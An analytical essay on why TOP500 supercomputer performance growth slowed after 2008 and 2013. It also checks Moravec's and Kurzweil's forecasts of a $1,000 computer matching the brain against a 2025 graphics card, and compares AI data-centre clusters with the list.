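Strohmaier reported at a conference in November 2020 that the total performance of the TOP500 systems had grown by about 80 percent a year until 2013 and by about 40 percent a year since. (Data Center Knowledge (2020) gives these rates as "180 percent" and "140 percent", which are the yearly multiples, not the growth.) He said that a thousandfold increase, which used to take 11 years, now took about 20. At the rounded growth rates, it would take 11.8 and 20.5 years.

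The slowdown is harder to judge from the top machine because its score rises in jumps, but the difference is large enough to see. The record rose from 1.338 teraflops in November 1997 to 33.86 petaflops in June 2013, set by China's Tianhe-2. That is 14.6 doublings in 187 months, or one every 13 months. On the November 2026 list, LineShine has 2,198 petaflops, 65 times Tianhe-2's score. That is 6.02 doublings in 161 months, or one every 27 months.

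At the old rate, the record would have doubled 12.6 times since June 2013 instead of six. The fastest computer on the November 2026 list would have reached about 210 exaflops, 95 times LineShine's score.

That comparison favours the old trend because it starts from Tianhe-2, which was almost twice as fast as the previous leader, Titan. If we start instead from Titan's 17.59 petaflops in November 2012, the doubling time is 13 months before that date and 24 months after it, and the projected record is about 120 exaflops. LineShine therefore falls short by a factor of somewhere between about 55 and 95, but growth slowed whichever starting point we use.

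Growth has also been slower at the end of the period than at the beginning. LineShine, which entered the list in June 2026, is almost exactly twice as fast as Frontier was in June 2022, so the latest doubling took four years.

Feitelson did not extend his formula to the first exaflop machine, but extending it from the 500th computer of 1997 gives spring 2021, about a year before Frontier. The date is close because the formula's low starting point offsets its growth rate, which is too high. It gives 0.74 teraflops for the leader in 1997, little more than half of ASCI Red's real score. By November 2026 the errors no longer cancel, and the formula gives 29 exaflops, 13 times the actual record.

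### The end of rising clock speeds

The usual explanation for the slowdown starts with clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Raising it speeds up almost any program. For decades, chipmakers could shrink transistors and raise the clock speed without the chip using more power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling. It broke down between about 2005 and 2007, when transistors became so small that leaking current overheated the chips.

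The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) compares single processors by how fast they run two standard sets of programs. Their speed rose by more than 50 percent a year until about 2004, and more slowly after that. Clock speeds stalled, mainly because faster clocks needed more power than was economical.

The chip industry had not expected this. Its companies jointly published a roadmap of what their suppliers would need to deliver. According to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001), the 1999 edition forecast clock speeds of 4.15 gigahertz in 2005. The 2001 edition raised that to 5.2. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) lists the new forecasts for later years as 6.7 gigahertz in 2007, 11.5 in 2010, 19.3 in 2013 and 28.8 in 2016. The Next Platform wrote in 2019 that processors rarely ran much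 faster than 3.5 gigahertz and that 5 was about the limit, so the forecast for 2016 was about six to eight times too high.

Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, told his audience that half of the past gains in clock speed had come from reducing the steps of logic in each cycle, and that designers were running out of steps to remove. The roadmap therefore assumed slower growth than in the past, but actual growth was much slower still. He also listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the roadmap, so its figures were partly targets. The 2007 edition started from a clock speed of 4.7 gigahertz and allowed a rise of at most 25 percent with each generation of chips.

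Dongarra and Walker's article contains two conflicting forecasts of clock speed. They cite an industry forecast of 6 gigahertz by 2009, and a design by Rick Stevens of Argonne for a 2.5-petaflop machine in 2010 with 128,000 processors running at 4.8 gigahertz. Later, in a passage about superconducting chips, they say that conventional clock speeds should peak at "a few GHz" because of power. The second forecast was correct, but the petaflop still arrived early because chipmakers had begun putting several cores on each chip and supercomputer builders had added accelerators, chips such as graphics processors that do many simple calculations at once. The trend line therefore predicted total performance correctly, even though the industry forecast of clock speed was wrong.

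### More cores but not more chips

In 2019, Strohmaier blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. In his account, the two ends of the list slowed at different times because they have different buyers. Many of the slower machines belong to companies, which are sensitive to price. When new computers offered a smaller improvement than before, companies bought smaller ones or none, so growth at the bottom of the list slowed at once. Government laboratories own most of the largest machines and have fairly stable annual budgets. They could save for another year or two and buy a bigger machine, which kept the list's total performance on its trend until 2013. After that they could not keep lengthening the time between purchases, partly because they also needed new memory, networks and storage.

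This explains the five-year gap between the two breaks, but it is hard to reconcile with what Strohmaier and colleagues found in 2015, when they separated the speed of each processor from the number of processors. They looked at new machines on each list, excluding those with accelerators or other unusual processors, and counted a whole chip, with all its cores, as one processor. Speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.45 a year both before and after 2008. The number of chips per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008, but by only 1.07 a year afterwards. Multiplying these factors gives total growth of 1.87 a year before 2008 and 1.55 after, which is almost exactly the change at the bottom of the list.

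Supercomputer growth slowed because builders no longer added chips at the old rate. Growth in the performance of each chip did not slow, at least as measured by Linpack, because extra cores made up for stalled clock speeds.

Three record machines show the same pattern at the top of the list. In June 1999 ASCI Red had 9,472 processors and ran at 2.1 teraflops. In late 2005 Blue Gene/L had 65,536 chips and ran at 280.6 teraflops. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores with 304 cores per processor (TOP500, 2026), or 45,360 processors.

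| | ASCI Red, 1999 | Blue Gene/L, 2005 | LineShine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 9,472 | 65,536 | 45,360 |
| Measured speed per chip | 0.22 gigaflops | 4.3 gigaflops | 48,500 gigaflops |

Speed per chip doubled every 18 months between the first two machines and every 19 months between the second and the third. The number of chips rose sevenfold in the first interval and fell by almost a third in the second. This comparison covers only three machines with very different designs, and Blue Gene/L used an unusually large number of small chips.

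In 2003, Feitelson saw a limit on the number of processors. Since 1997, no machine on the list had used more than about 10,000, and he thought the main reason was the difficulty of managing so many, including finding and replacing faulty ones. He wrote that if the limit held, performance at the top would slow to the Moore's law rate, doubling every 18 months. He expected builders to break the limit, and they did with Blue Gene/L. But since 2013, record performance has grown more slowly than even the Moore's law rate.

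Strohmaier's 2019 explanation may still be partly right. Linpack divides easily among cores, so a chip with twice as many cores can score almost twice as high, but many other programs gain less from the extra cores. If customers found that new chips sped up their own work less than they raised Linpack scores, they had less reason to buy more of them. The end of rising clock speeds could then have contributed to the smaller growth in chip numbers, although nobody seems to have tested this.

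### Power and budgets

Power could limit the number of chips more directly. Gietl and Meuer warned in 2009 that an exaflop machine would need hundreds of megawatts if efficiency did not improve. They expected IBM's Sequoia, then due in 2012, to perform about 3 billion operations per second per watt. At that efficiency, an exaflop takes about 330 megawatts. The same article quotes Frank Baetke of Hewlett-Packard saying that cutting clock speed by 20 percent would halve a machine's power use. That is roughly right, because a slower chip can also run at a lower voltage, so its power use falls with about the cube of its clock speed (0.8³ = 0.51). This saving is a good reason to prefer many slow cores to a few fast ones.

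*TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) found that the highest power draw of any listed supercomputer had risen from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 in 2017, when Tianhe-2 drew the most. At the same growth rate, it would reach almost 160 megawatts by 2027, but the target for exaflop machines was only 20 to 30. A computing centre that has used up its building's power supply has to build a larger one, rent computers elsewhere or wait for more efficient chips, and each option slows its growth.

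The timing fits the top of the list, since Tianhe-2 was already close to the target range when the total fell below its trend in June 2013, but it fits the bottom less well. Power use in the middle of the list had also grown, though by less, and Feldman admits that the power data are sketchier than the speed data.

The limit on power is also partly financial. *SC'25 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy has offered companies land at Argonne for AI data centres using up to a gigawatt. A government laboratory with a steady budget would struggle to pay for that much electricity, but the machine would be physically possible.

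There is little evidence on budgets, because the TOP500 does not record what machines cost. In 2020 Strohmaier said that a global economic downturn in 2013 had led research institutions to postpone replacing machines by at least two years, which differed from the explanation he had given a year earlier. A downturn could explain a temporary dip, but growth stayed slow after the economy recovered. The same objection applies to blaming the 2008 break on the financial crisis.

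Slower growth in spending also seems too small to fully explain the slowdown. Feldman reports that one analyst firm had cut its growth forecast for the supercomputer market from 7.3 percent a year to 5.8, and another from 7.0 to 4.7. These are only revenue forecasts, but if they are even roughly right, spending growth fell by a couple of percentage points while growth in the total speed of the list fell from 80 percent to 40.

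### Older machines and the November 2026 list

Owners are also keeping their machines longer. Feitelson counted about 300 new computers on the list every year between 1997 and 2003. Strohmaier and colleagues reported an average of about 190 new computers at each half-yearly update until 2012, a pace that replaces the equivalent of the whole list in about 16 months. The average age of a listed computer rose from 7.6 months in 2008 to more than 15 in 2013, according to The Next Platform's 2019 article.

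The November 2026 list has only 27 new computers, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500. A year earlier there were 45, which The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) already described as weak. At 27 replacements every six months, renewing the whole list would take more than nine years. Even so, the speed needed to reach many of the lower ranks rose.

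When owners replace their computers less often, the list's total performance necessarily grows more slowly. The age of the machines is therefore closer to a description of the slowdown than a cause, though people often cite it as one. Why owners wait longer is still unexplained. The possible reasons are those already discussed, namely smaller gains from each new chip, power limits and money.

The latest fall in turnover may have a more specific cause. Lockwood reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips shipped in large numbers for most of a year before they began to appear on the TOP500 in November 2025. Strohmaier suggested that scientific centres were uneasy about the chips. Lockwood, who has worked for Microsoft and now works for the storage company VAST Data, thinks the centres could not get them, because the large AI companies were ahead in the queue. Neither explanation could apply to the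 breaks of 2008 and 2013.

At the same conference, Strohmaier said of the slowdown, "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason". That is a fair summary, given the explanations he had offered in 2015, 2019 and 2020. The finding about chip numbers is the best supported, because it comes from the lists and the factors multiply to the right total. It shows how growth slowed but doesn't explain why buyers stopped adding chips.

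### Machines missing from the list

Some of the slowdown may be an artifact of the list, because owners decide whether to submit a result. Lockwood writes that China has stopped submitting and that AI companies and large cloud providers "never really started". The Next Platform reports that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois boycotts the list. Lockwood also mentions that retired machines are removed from the list long before newer ones would have displaced them.

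China planned to have an exaflop machine in 2020, but the first Chinese computer of that speed on the TOP500 list was LineShine, in 2026. TOP500 reported no other large Chinese system alongside it. Frontier was the first exaflop machine submitted to the list, but an earlier one may have existed. If so, the trend line's forecast was off by less than three and a half years.

But missing Chinese machines cannot explain the breaks in the trend. Chinese computers led every list from June 2013 to November 2017, so China was still submitting its best machines when growth in the total slowed. The 2008 break was at the bottom of the list, where a few missing very large machines would make very little difference.

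The absence of AI companies is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the list to measure computing in general. These companies have rarely submitted machines, before or after 2013, so their absence did not cause a sudden break. But their share of the world's computing has grown enormously, so the list covers a smaller share each year. The TOP500 growth rate, which was a fair guide to the largest computers in 2000, mainly describes publicly funded scientific computing in 2026.

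### Linpack and HPCG

The list could also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. Strohmaier and colleagues acknowledge that Linpack results depend very little on the speed of a computer's memory. Results on HPCG, the test on which LineShine reaches only 22 petaflops, depend heavily on it. HPCG also solves a large system of equations, but each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. The processor therefore does little arithmetic on each number before it has to fetch the next one, and most of its arithmetic circuits are idle while it waits.

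Linpack can still be a good guide to growth despite LineShine's low HPCG score. If useful speed were always one percent of the Linpack score, both would have the same doubling time. Strohmaier and colleagues compared top Linpack scores with the speeds of programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for outstanding scientific programs on supercomputers. From 1993 to 2014, the winners' speed grew by a factor of 1.85 a year and the top Linpack score by 1.89. The winners averaged about half the speed of the top Linpack machine, with little sign of a widening gap. Experts had tuned these programs for months, so ordinary ones probably did worse, but Linpack was a good guide to the rate of growth over those two decades.

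Judging by HPCG scores, progress at the top in recent years has been much slower for programs limited by memory than even the flattened Linpack curve suggests. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku reached 16 petaflops on HPCG and 442 petaflops on Linpack. LineShine's score is 1.4 times as high on HPCG and 5 times as high on Linpack. The newest chips may help at lower ranks. Strohmaier pointed out in 2025 that Blackwell machines rank higher on HPCG than on Linpack because their memory is faster.

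A program can also run faster while using a smaller share of a machine's peak speed. The team that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize wanted to predict tsunamis off the Pacific coast of North America. Direct methods would have taken ten years on a computer sustaining an exaflop. The team did most of the work in advance, in 621 runs that each took about an hour on 512 graphics processors, so the final step after an earthquake takes less than 0.2 seconds. Lockwood describes how they also compared two versions of their code on El Capitan. The faster version used 5.2 percent of the machine's peak speed, compared with 5.5 percent for the slower one.

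## Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts for a $1,000 computer

The TOP500 lists leave out price, so a laboratory can keep up with the trend by spending more. Two well-known forecasts avoid this problem by fixing the budget at $1,000. Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each predicted when that amount would buy as much computing as a human brain performs.

### Moravec's forecast

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, the lower of the two estimates that Bostrom used. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and home computers to have it "before 2030".

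Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to exceed the brain's computing power within a decade. But he didn't think anyone would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do.

Moravec based his date on a graph of 150 calculators and computers built between 1900 and 1997. By his account, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He thought the graph showed signs that doubling times might shorten further, but his forecast didn't depend on that. He put the price of 1 MIPS in 1990 at $1,000. Reaching 100 million MIPS for the same price takes 26.6 doublings, which would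 end in 2016 at the 12-month rate and in late 2029 at the 18-month rate. His forecast of the 2020s therefore left room for growth to slow down.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of 10 trillion operations per second for the brain. He had expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. The 1998 forecast was for a hundred times as much computing per dollar by roughly the same date.

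### Kurzweil's forecast and its changing dates

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection.

He also assumed that the growth rate itself would rise. On his graph of 49 machines, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by the time he was writing. He explained this with a small model. Let V be the computing that a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the total spending on computing. In slightly simplified notation:

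V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

The first equation makes computing per dollar proportional to knowledge. In the second, the world's computers help engineers to design better ones, so knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing people buy. If spending N is constant, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate of V rises with it, and Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay has an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential, but the equations do imply one.)

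He then fitted a curve to the twentieth-century data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This curve's doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. The curve reaches 2 × 10^16 in late 2023, consistent with Kurzweil's date of "around the year 2023".

The model's weak point is its first equation. Kurzweil calls the equation conservative because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. But engineers may make the easy improvements first. Each doubling would then take more knowledge than the last, and growth could stay steady or slow down even while spending rises.

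His figures also seem inconsistent with his stated assumptions. The essay says that its figures from 2000 onwards assume a kind of calculation suited to neural networks, which is at least 100 times cheaper than the conventional kind and brings the date forward by about six years. Yet the formula gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second for 2000, roughly what an ordinary PC could do, and reaches the brain's capacity in 2023 without applying that saving. If the hundredfold saving was meant to be applied to the formula's results, the date should have been about 2018.

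Kurzweil's dates changed from text to text. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a personal computer to match the brain by about 2020, and the 2001 essay repeats that date a few paragraphs after giving 2023. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowered the brain estimate to 10^16 but projected that the trend would reach it only in 2025, whereas the 2001 formula passes 10^16 at the end of 2022. Kurzweil kept the 2020 date by adding other sources of speed, including special-purpose chips, analog circuits and idle computers on the internet. Computerwoche listed only the earlier date in its summary of his predictions.

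| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | When $1,000 buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | about 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | about 2023, or "around 2020" |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | 2025 on the trend, about 2020 with special hardware |

The later part of the 2005 forecast depends much more on growth speeding up. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, the book predicts that $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months.

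### Testing the forecasts on a graphics card

NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. US consumer prices had risen by a factor of 1.95 since 1998 and 1.79 since 2001, so the card cost about $1,026 in the 1998 dollars of Moravec's paper and $1,115 in the 2001 dollars of Kurzweil's essay. It is therefore close to the $1,000 computer that both men had in mind.

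The card's peak speed is 104.8 teraflops at 32 bits. Dividing this by the adjusted prices gives 1.02 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000 for Moravec's forecast and 9.4 × 10^13 for Kurzweil's. The card reaches Moravec's target of 10^14 almost exactly, in the middle of the decade he named. It falls short of Kurzweil's target of 2 × 10^16 by a factor of about 210, more than a year after his date.

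The next table repeats the calculation at lower precision and for a whole computer, assuming the other parts cost $1,500. The speeds at 16 and 8 bits are the higher of NVIDIA's published rates. They halve if the card keeps its running totals at 32 bits.

| Bits per number | Peak speed (teraflops) | Moravec's target, card alone | Moravec's target, whole PC | Kurzweil's target, card alone | Kurzweil's target, whole PC |
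|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 105 | 1.0 times | 0.6 times | 1/210 | 1/370 |
| 16 | 419 | 4.1 times | 2.3 times | 1/53 | 1/93 |
| 8 | 838 | 8.2 times | 4.7 times | 1/27 | 1/47 |
| 4 | 1,676 | 16 times | 9.3 times | 1/13 | 1/23 |

Kurzweil's forecast fails in every row of the table. NVIDIA advertises twice the 4-bit speed listed there, assuming that the card can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but even that is less than a sixth of what he predicted. His unit makes the comparison slightly worse for his forecast, because updating one connection in a neural network takes a multiplication and an addition, which chipmakers count as two operations.

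Low precision is still the fairer test of Kurzweil's forecast, since he was counting neural-network calculations, and it makes him less late. To reach his figure, the computing that $1,000 buys has to double 4.7 times from its January 2025 level at 8 bits, a factor of 27, compared with 7.7 times at 32 bits.

For Moravec the verdict does change. A whole PC has only 60 percent of the speed he forecast at 32 bits, though it reaches that speed at 16 bits. The result also depends on how one converts his unit, millions of instructions per second (MIPS), to floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* warns that the two are not directly comparable and uses a conversion rule based on past computers. Under that rule, his 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which the whole PC reaches even at 32 bits. By most ways of counting, Moravec's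 speed forecast was met five years before the date he gave.

People who check Moravec's forecast usually look only at speed, but he also estimated how much memory a machine would need to match the brain. His figure was 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He noted that this fitted a rule of thumb in computing, one megabyte for each MIPS, which lets a computer run through its whole memory in about a second. Machines with too little memory for their speed, he wrote, seem fast but can run only small programs. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of Moravec's figure, so by his standard the $1,000 brain had not arrived in 2025.

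He also wrongly expected components based on quantum interference to start replacing ordinary transistors within about a decade. The RTX 5090 uses ordinary silicon transistors.

### How fast price-performance has grown

Growth in speed per dollar had slowed long before 2025. AI Impacts found in 2017 that the price of 32-bit computing on the cheapest hardware was falling by a factor of ten every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. Speed per dollar was therefore doubling every 3 to 4.8 years, instead of every 1.2 years.

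Measurements of this kind vary a lot with the hardware chosen. Grace (2015) read a price of about $1 per gigaflop for 2015 off an extension of Moravec's graph and put the actual price at $3, so hardware seemed to be behind his forecast. But NVIDIA's GTX 980 graphics card, which launched at $549 in September 2014, had a peak speed of about 5 teraflops, or 11 cents per gigaflop, which would put hardware well ahead of the forecast.

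Comparing the GTX 980 with the RTX 5090 also shows that much of the improvement since 2014 is available only to programs that tolerate short numbers. After inflation, 32-bit speed per dollar rose less than eightfold in just over ten years, a doubling time of 3.5 years. If a program can use 8-bit numbers on the newer card, the gain is about 62-fold and the doubling time is 1.7 years. These are only two cards, and the newer one is a more expensive model for its time, which probably makes growth look slower than it was.

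The most quoted estimate for AI chips is that performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent a year, doubling every 2.6 years (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*). Epoch AI, the research institute that published the estimate, bases its prices on eight-chip servers, so they include the cost of the server and the connections between chips.

Epoch AI now estimates a higher growth rate of 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. The new estimate uses the prices of chips without their servers and averages over all chips bought in each quarter, weighted by spending. To compare chips that use different precisions, it multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

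The uncertainty range is wide, from 36 to 66 percent a year, because the period covers little more than one change of chip generation. Price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison supports the average. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

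By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Counting eight bit-operations as one 8-bit operation, $1,000 bought 1.75 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, less than half of what the RTX 5090 offers at its launch price. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA earns relatively high margins on its AI chips, so their price reflects more than the cost of making them.

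These rates give a rough date for Kurzweil's milestone of 2 × 10^16 operations per second for $1,000. Starting from the RTX 5090 at 8 bits, the milestone would arrive in about 2033 with a doubling time of 1.7 years, or about 2037 with 2.6 years. At 32 bits, the dates would be 2038 and 2045, even with the same AI-chip rates, which are generous at that precision. The milestone would therefore arrive 10 to 22 years later than Kurzweil predicted.

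### Kurzweil's defence of the trend

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil argues in his defence that computing per dollar has risen exponentially since 1939, and that nobody could have been planning to meet the trend for the first forty years because nobody knew about it. In a talk that year, he said that a Google computer now performed 130 billion calculations per second per dollar and that a new NVIDIA chip performed half a trillion.

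Those figures are 1.3 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14 per $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay critical of Kurzweil, notes that the 2023 figure was supposed to be around 10^16 and that his own data fell two orders of magnitude short. It also objects that the 2024 book avoids quantified predictions. The essay predicts that $1,000 will buy 10^15 or 10^16 operations per second by 2045, and 10^19 at most. The low end looks too pessimistic, at least for low-precision numbers. At 8 bits, the RTX 5090 already gives 4.2 × 10^14 for $1,000 in 2025 money, a little over one doubling away from 10^15.

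Kurzweil and his critic are partly discussing different claims. Few people dispute that computer performance has grown exponentially over the long run. The National Research Council wrote in 2011 that Kurzweil's exact numbers were open to debate but that performance had clearly followed this pattern throughout the twentieth century. But Kurzweil based his dates on a stronger claim, that the growth rate would keep rising, and a chart of steady growth since 1939 does not support that.

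The formula from 2001 makes it possible to separate the effect of the missing acceleration from that of a slowdown in growth. For January 2025 it gives 5 × 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000, more than 500 times what the RTX 5090 delivers at 32 bits. If growth had continued at the formula's rate for 2000, without accelerating, the figure would have been 4.4 × 10^15, still 47 times what the card delivers. Between the formula's value for 2000 and the card, the doubling time averages 20 months at 32 bits and between 16 and 17 months at 8 bits, compared with the 14 months that the formula gives for 2000. Growth therefore slowed down, and at 32 bits the slowdown accounts for more of the error than the missing acceleration does.

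Kurzweil answered this in the original essay. He wrote that every computing technology follows an S-shaped curve, that Moore's law would run out by 2019, and that something else, probably three-dimensional circuits, would then restore fast growth. A slow period between two technologies fits that account reasonably well. But the essay gives no way to predict how long such a period lasts, and a delay of even a few years would have made the predicted date for the $1,000 brain wrong.

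### Why the fastest machines stayed closer to schedule

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also predicted that supercomputers would reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010. Tianhe-2 took the TOP500 record past that speed in June 2013, three years later than he predicted. The $1,000 computer will probably be at least ten years late.

Part of the reason is that the supercomputer forecast looked only nine years ahead, so an error in the growth rate had less time to compound. The other part is that a machine's speed equals the speed each dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars spent, and spending can change a great deal.

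Moravec describes a case in which spending per computer shrank. General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet the computers that AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS. The field started on machines as expensive as supercomputers, then moved to ones costing a few million dollars, then to $100,000 minicomputers and $10,000 workstations. Falling budgets cancelled out the improvement in hardware, so anyone judging progress by those laboratories' computers would have seen none.

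Government supercomputers, by contrast, became more expensive. ASCI White cost $85 million in 2000, and Frontier, the first exaflop machine on the TOP500, cost about $600 million, a fourfold increase after inflation. Measured speed doubled almost 18 times between the two machines, and higher spending accounts for only two of those doublings. Without the extra spending, speed would have doubled every 16 to 17 months instead of every 14 to 15.

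Spending matters far more for AI chips. According to Epoch AI's data, buyers spent $3.8 billion on them in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending rose 16-fold in less than three years, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. As a result, the computing power bought each quarter grew 40-fold, doubling about every six months. Larger budgets accounted for three-quarters of those doublings.

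## AI clusters that the TOP500 leaves out

Few of the machines that companies build with AI chips enter the TOP500. A Linpack run ties up engineers and computer time that could be earning money, and owners may not want competitors to know how many large clusters they have (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). The combined speed of the list's 500 machines rose by only 4.4 percent between June and November 2026, to 19.57 exaflops (翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links the record-low number of new entries to AI data centres, which are absorbing new hardware.

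### How Epoch AI counted the clusters

Pilz and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, looked for machines that had AI chips on a single campus and were at least 1 percent as fast as the fastest such machine at the time. They ran automated web searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. This gave about 2,500 possible machines, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used the TOP500, where they could work out a machine's AI chip count from its core count.

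The resulting dataset covers about 500 clusters. It lists peak speeds, which the researchers usually calculated by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's advertised speed.

They compared their totals with estimates of chip production and company holdings and concluded that they had found 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Coverage varied widely by company. They found about 43 percent of the H100 chips that Meta reported owning, none of Apple's, and less than 4 percent of the chips that Google designs for its own use.

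The dataset's coverage is better for the largest machines, which are the ones that matter for measuring growth in the record. It has a plausible matching cluster for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Some leading clusters are probably still missing, so the true record may have been higher at times.

### Growth in speed, cost and power

Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to 57 clusters that were among the world's ten fastest when they opened. The table gives the results at 16 bits, with the doubling times they imply.

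| | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a leading cluster | 2.54 times | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.60 times | 18 months |
| Speed per chip | 1.60 times | 18 months |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.92 times | 13 months |
| Speed per dollar | 1.36 times | 27 months |
| Power | 1.95 times | 12 months |
| Speed per watt | 1.34 times | 28 months |

More chips and faster chips contributed equally to the growth in speed. The hardware cost per chip also rose by about 20 percent a year, so part of the gain in speed per chip came from buying more expensive chips.

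Summit, the leading machine in 2019, had 27,648 AI chips, cost about $200 million and needed 13 megawatts. Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis, had 200,000 chips by March 2025, at an estimated cost of $7 billion, and needed about 300 megawatts. The researchers expect most of the cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

The record grew more slowly than the 9-month doubling time suggests. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit at 16 bits, which is one doubling every 14 months counting from June 2018, when Summit entered the TOP500. That is close to the TOP500 record's rate before 2013. The fitted line is steeper because Summit was far above it at the start. Pilz and colleagues could not tell whether Summit and other early machines were that far ahead or the data they had for the period were incomplete.

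They compare their figure of 2.5 times a year for AI clusters with 1.45 for the TOP500 leader between 1994 and 2023, which they took from another study. The 1.45 figure is too low for the whole period, since Simon's speeds for the leader in 1993 and 2025 imply growth of about 1.7 times a year. AI clusters still grew faster, but by a smaller margin.

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI tracks individual AI data centres with satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This estimate relies on only ten data points. When Epoch AI varied them at random within their likely errors, annual growth ranged from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 5.1.

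The latest record that Epoch AI lists as observed is Meta's Prometheus site, with 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026. Pilz and colleagues had projected 500,000 for June by extending their own trend. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Epoch AI's definition of a data centre can include buildings several kilometres apart that may not share a network, so a site can contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents for another site, Colossus 2, in July 2026, and expected nothing much larger until the second half of 2027.

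Power is a useful check on these figures because it doesn't depend on how many bits a calculation uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing hardware at New Carlisle, an Amazon site that Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts in November. TOP500 lists LineShine at 42.2 megawatts. Simon's rough estimate for the entire TOP500, including storage and infrastructure, is about a gigawatt, roughly the same as New Carlisle alone. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that Epoch AI put the cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion in May.

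Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The 15 million in an earlier estimate would need more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At 16 bits, 20.2 million H100s would have a combined peak of about 20,000 exaflops, a thousand times the TOP500's total, although the TOP500 counts 64-bit operations.

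### Prometheus, LineShine and the old trend

An H100's peak speed is about 990 teraflops at 16 bits, half its peak at 8 bits. If the chips at Prometheus have the same ratio, the site's 16-bit peak in May was about 750 exaflops. The next table compares this with the fastest listed machine and with the TOP500 record's pre-2013 trend, extended to November 2026.

| | Bits | Speed in exaflops |
|---|---|---|
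| LineShine | 64 | 2.2, measured |
| Pre-2013 trend | 64 | 120 to 210, projected |
| Prometheus | 16 | 750, peak |

Prometheus is therefore 3.6 to 6 times above the old trend, while LineShine is far below it. Peak speed overstates the performance Prometheus would achieve in practice. Pilz and colleagues assume that training runs achieve about 40 percent of peak, which would be 300 exaflops for Prometheus, still faster than LineShine.

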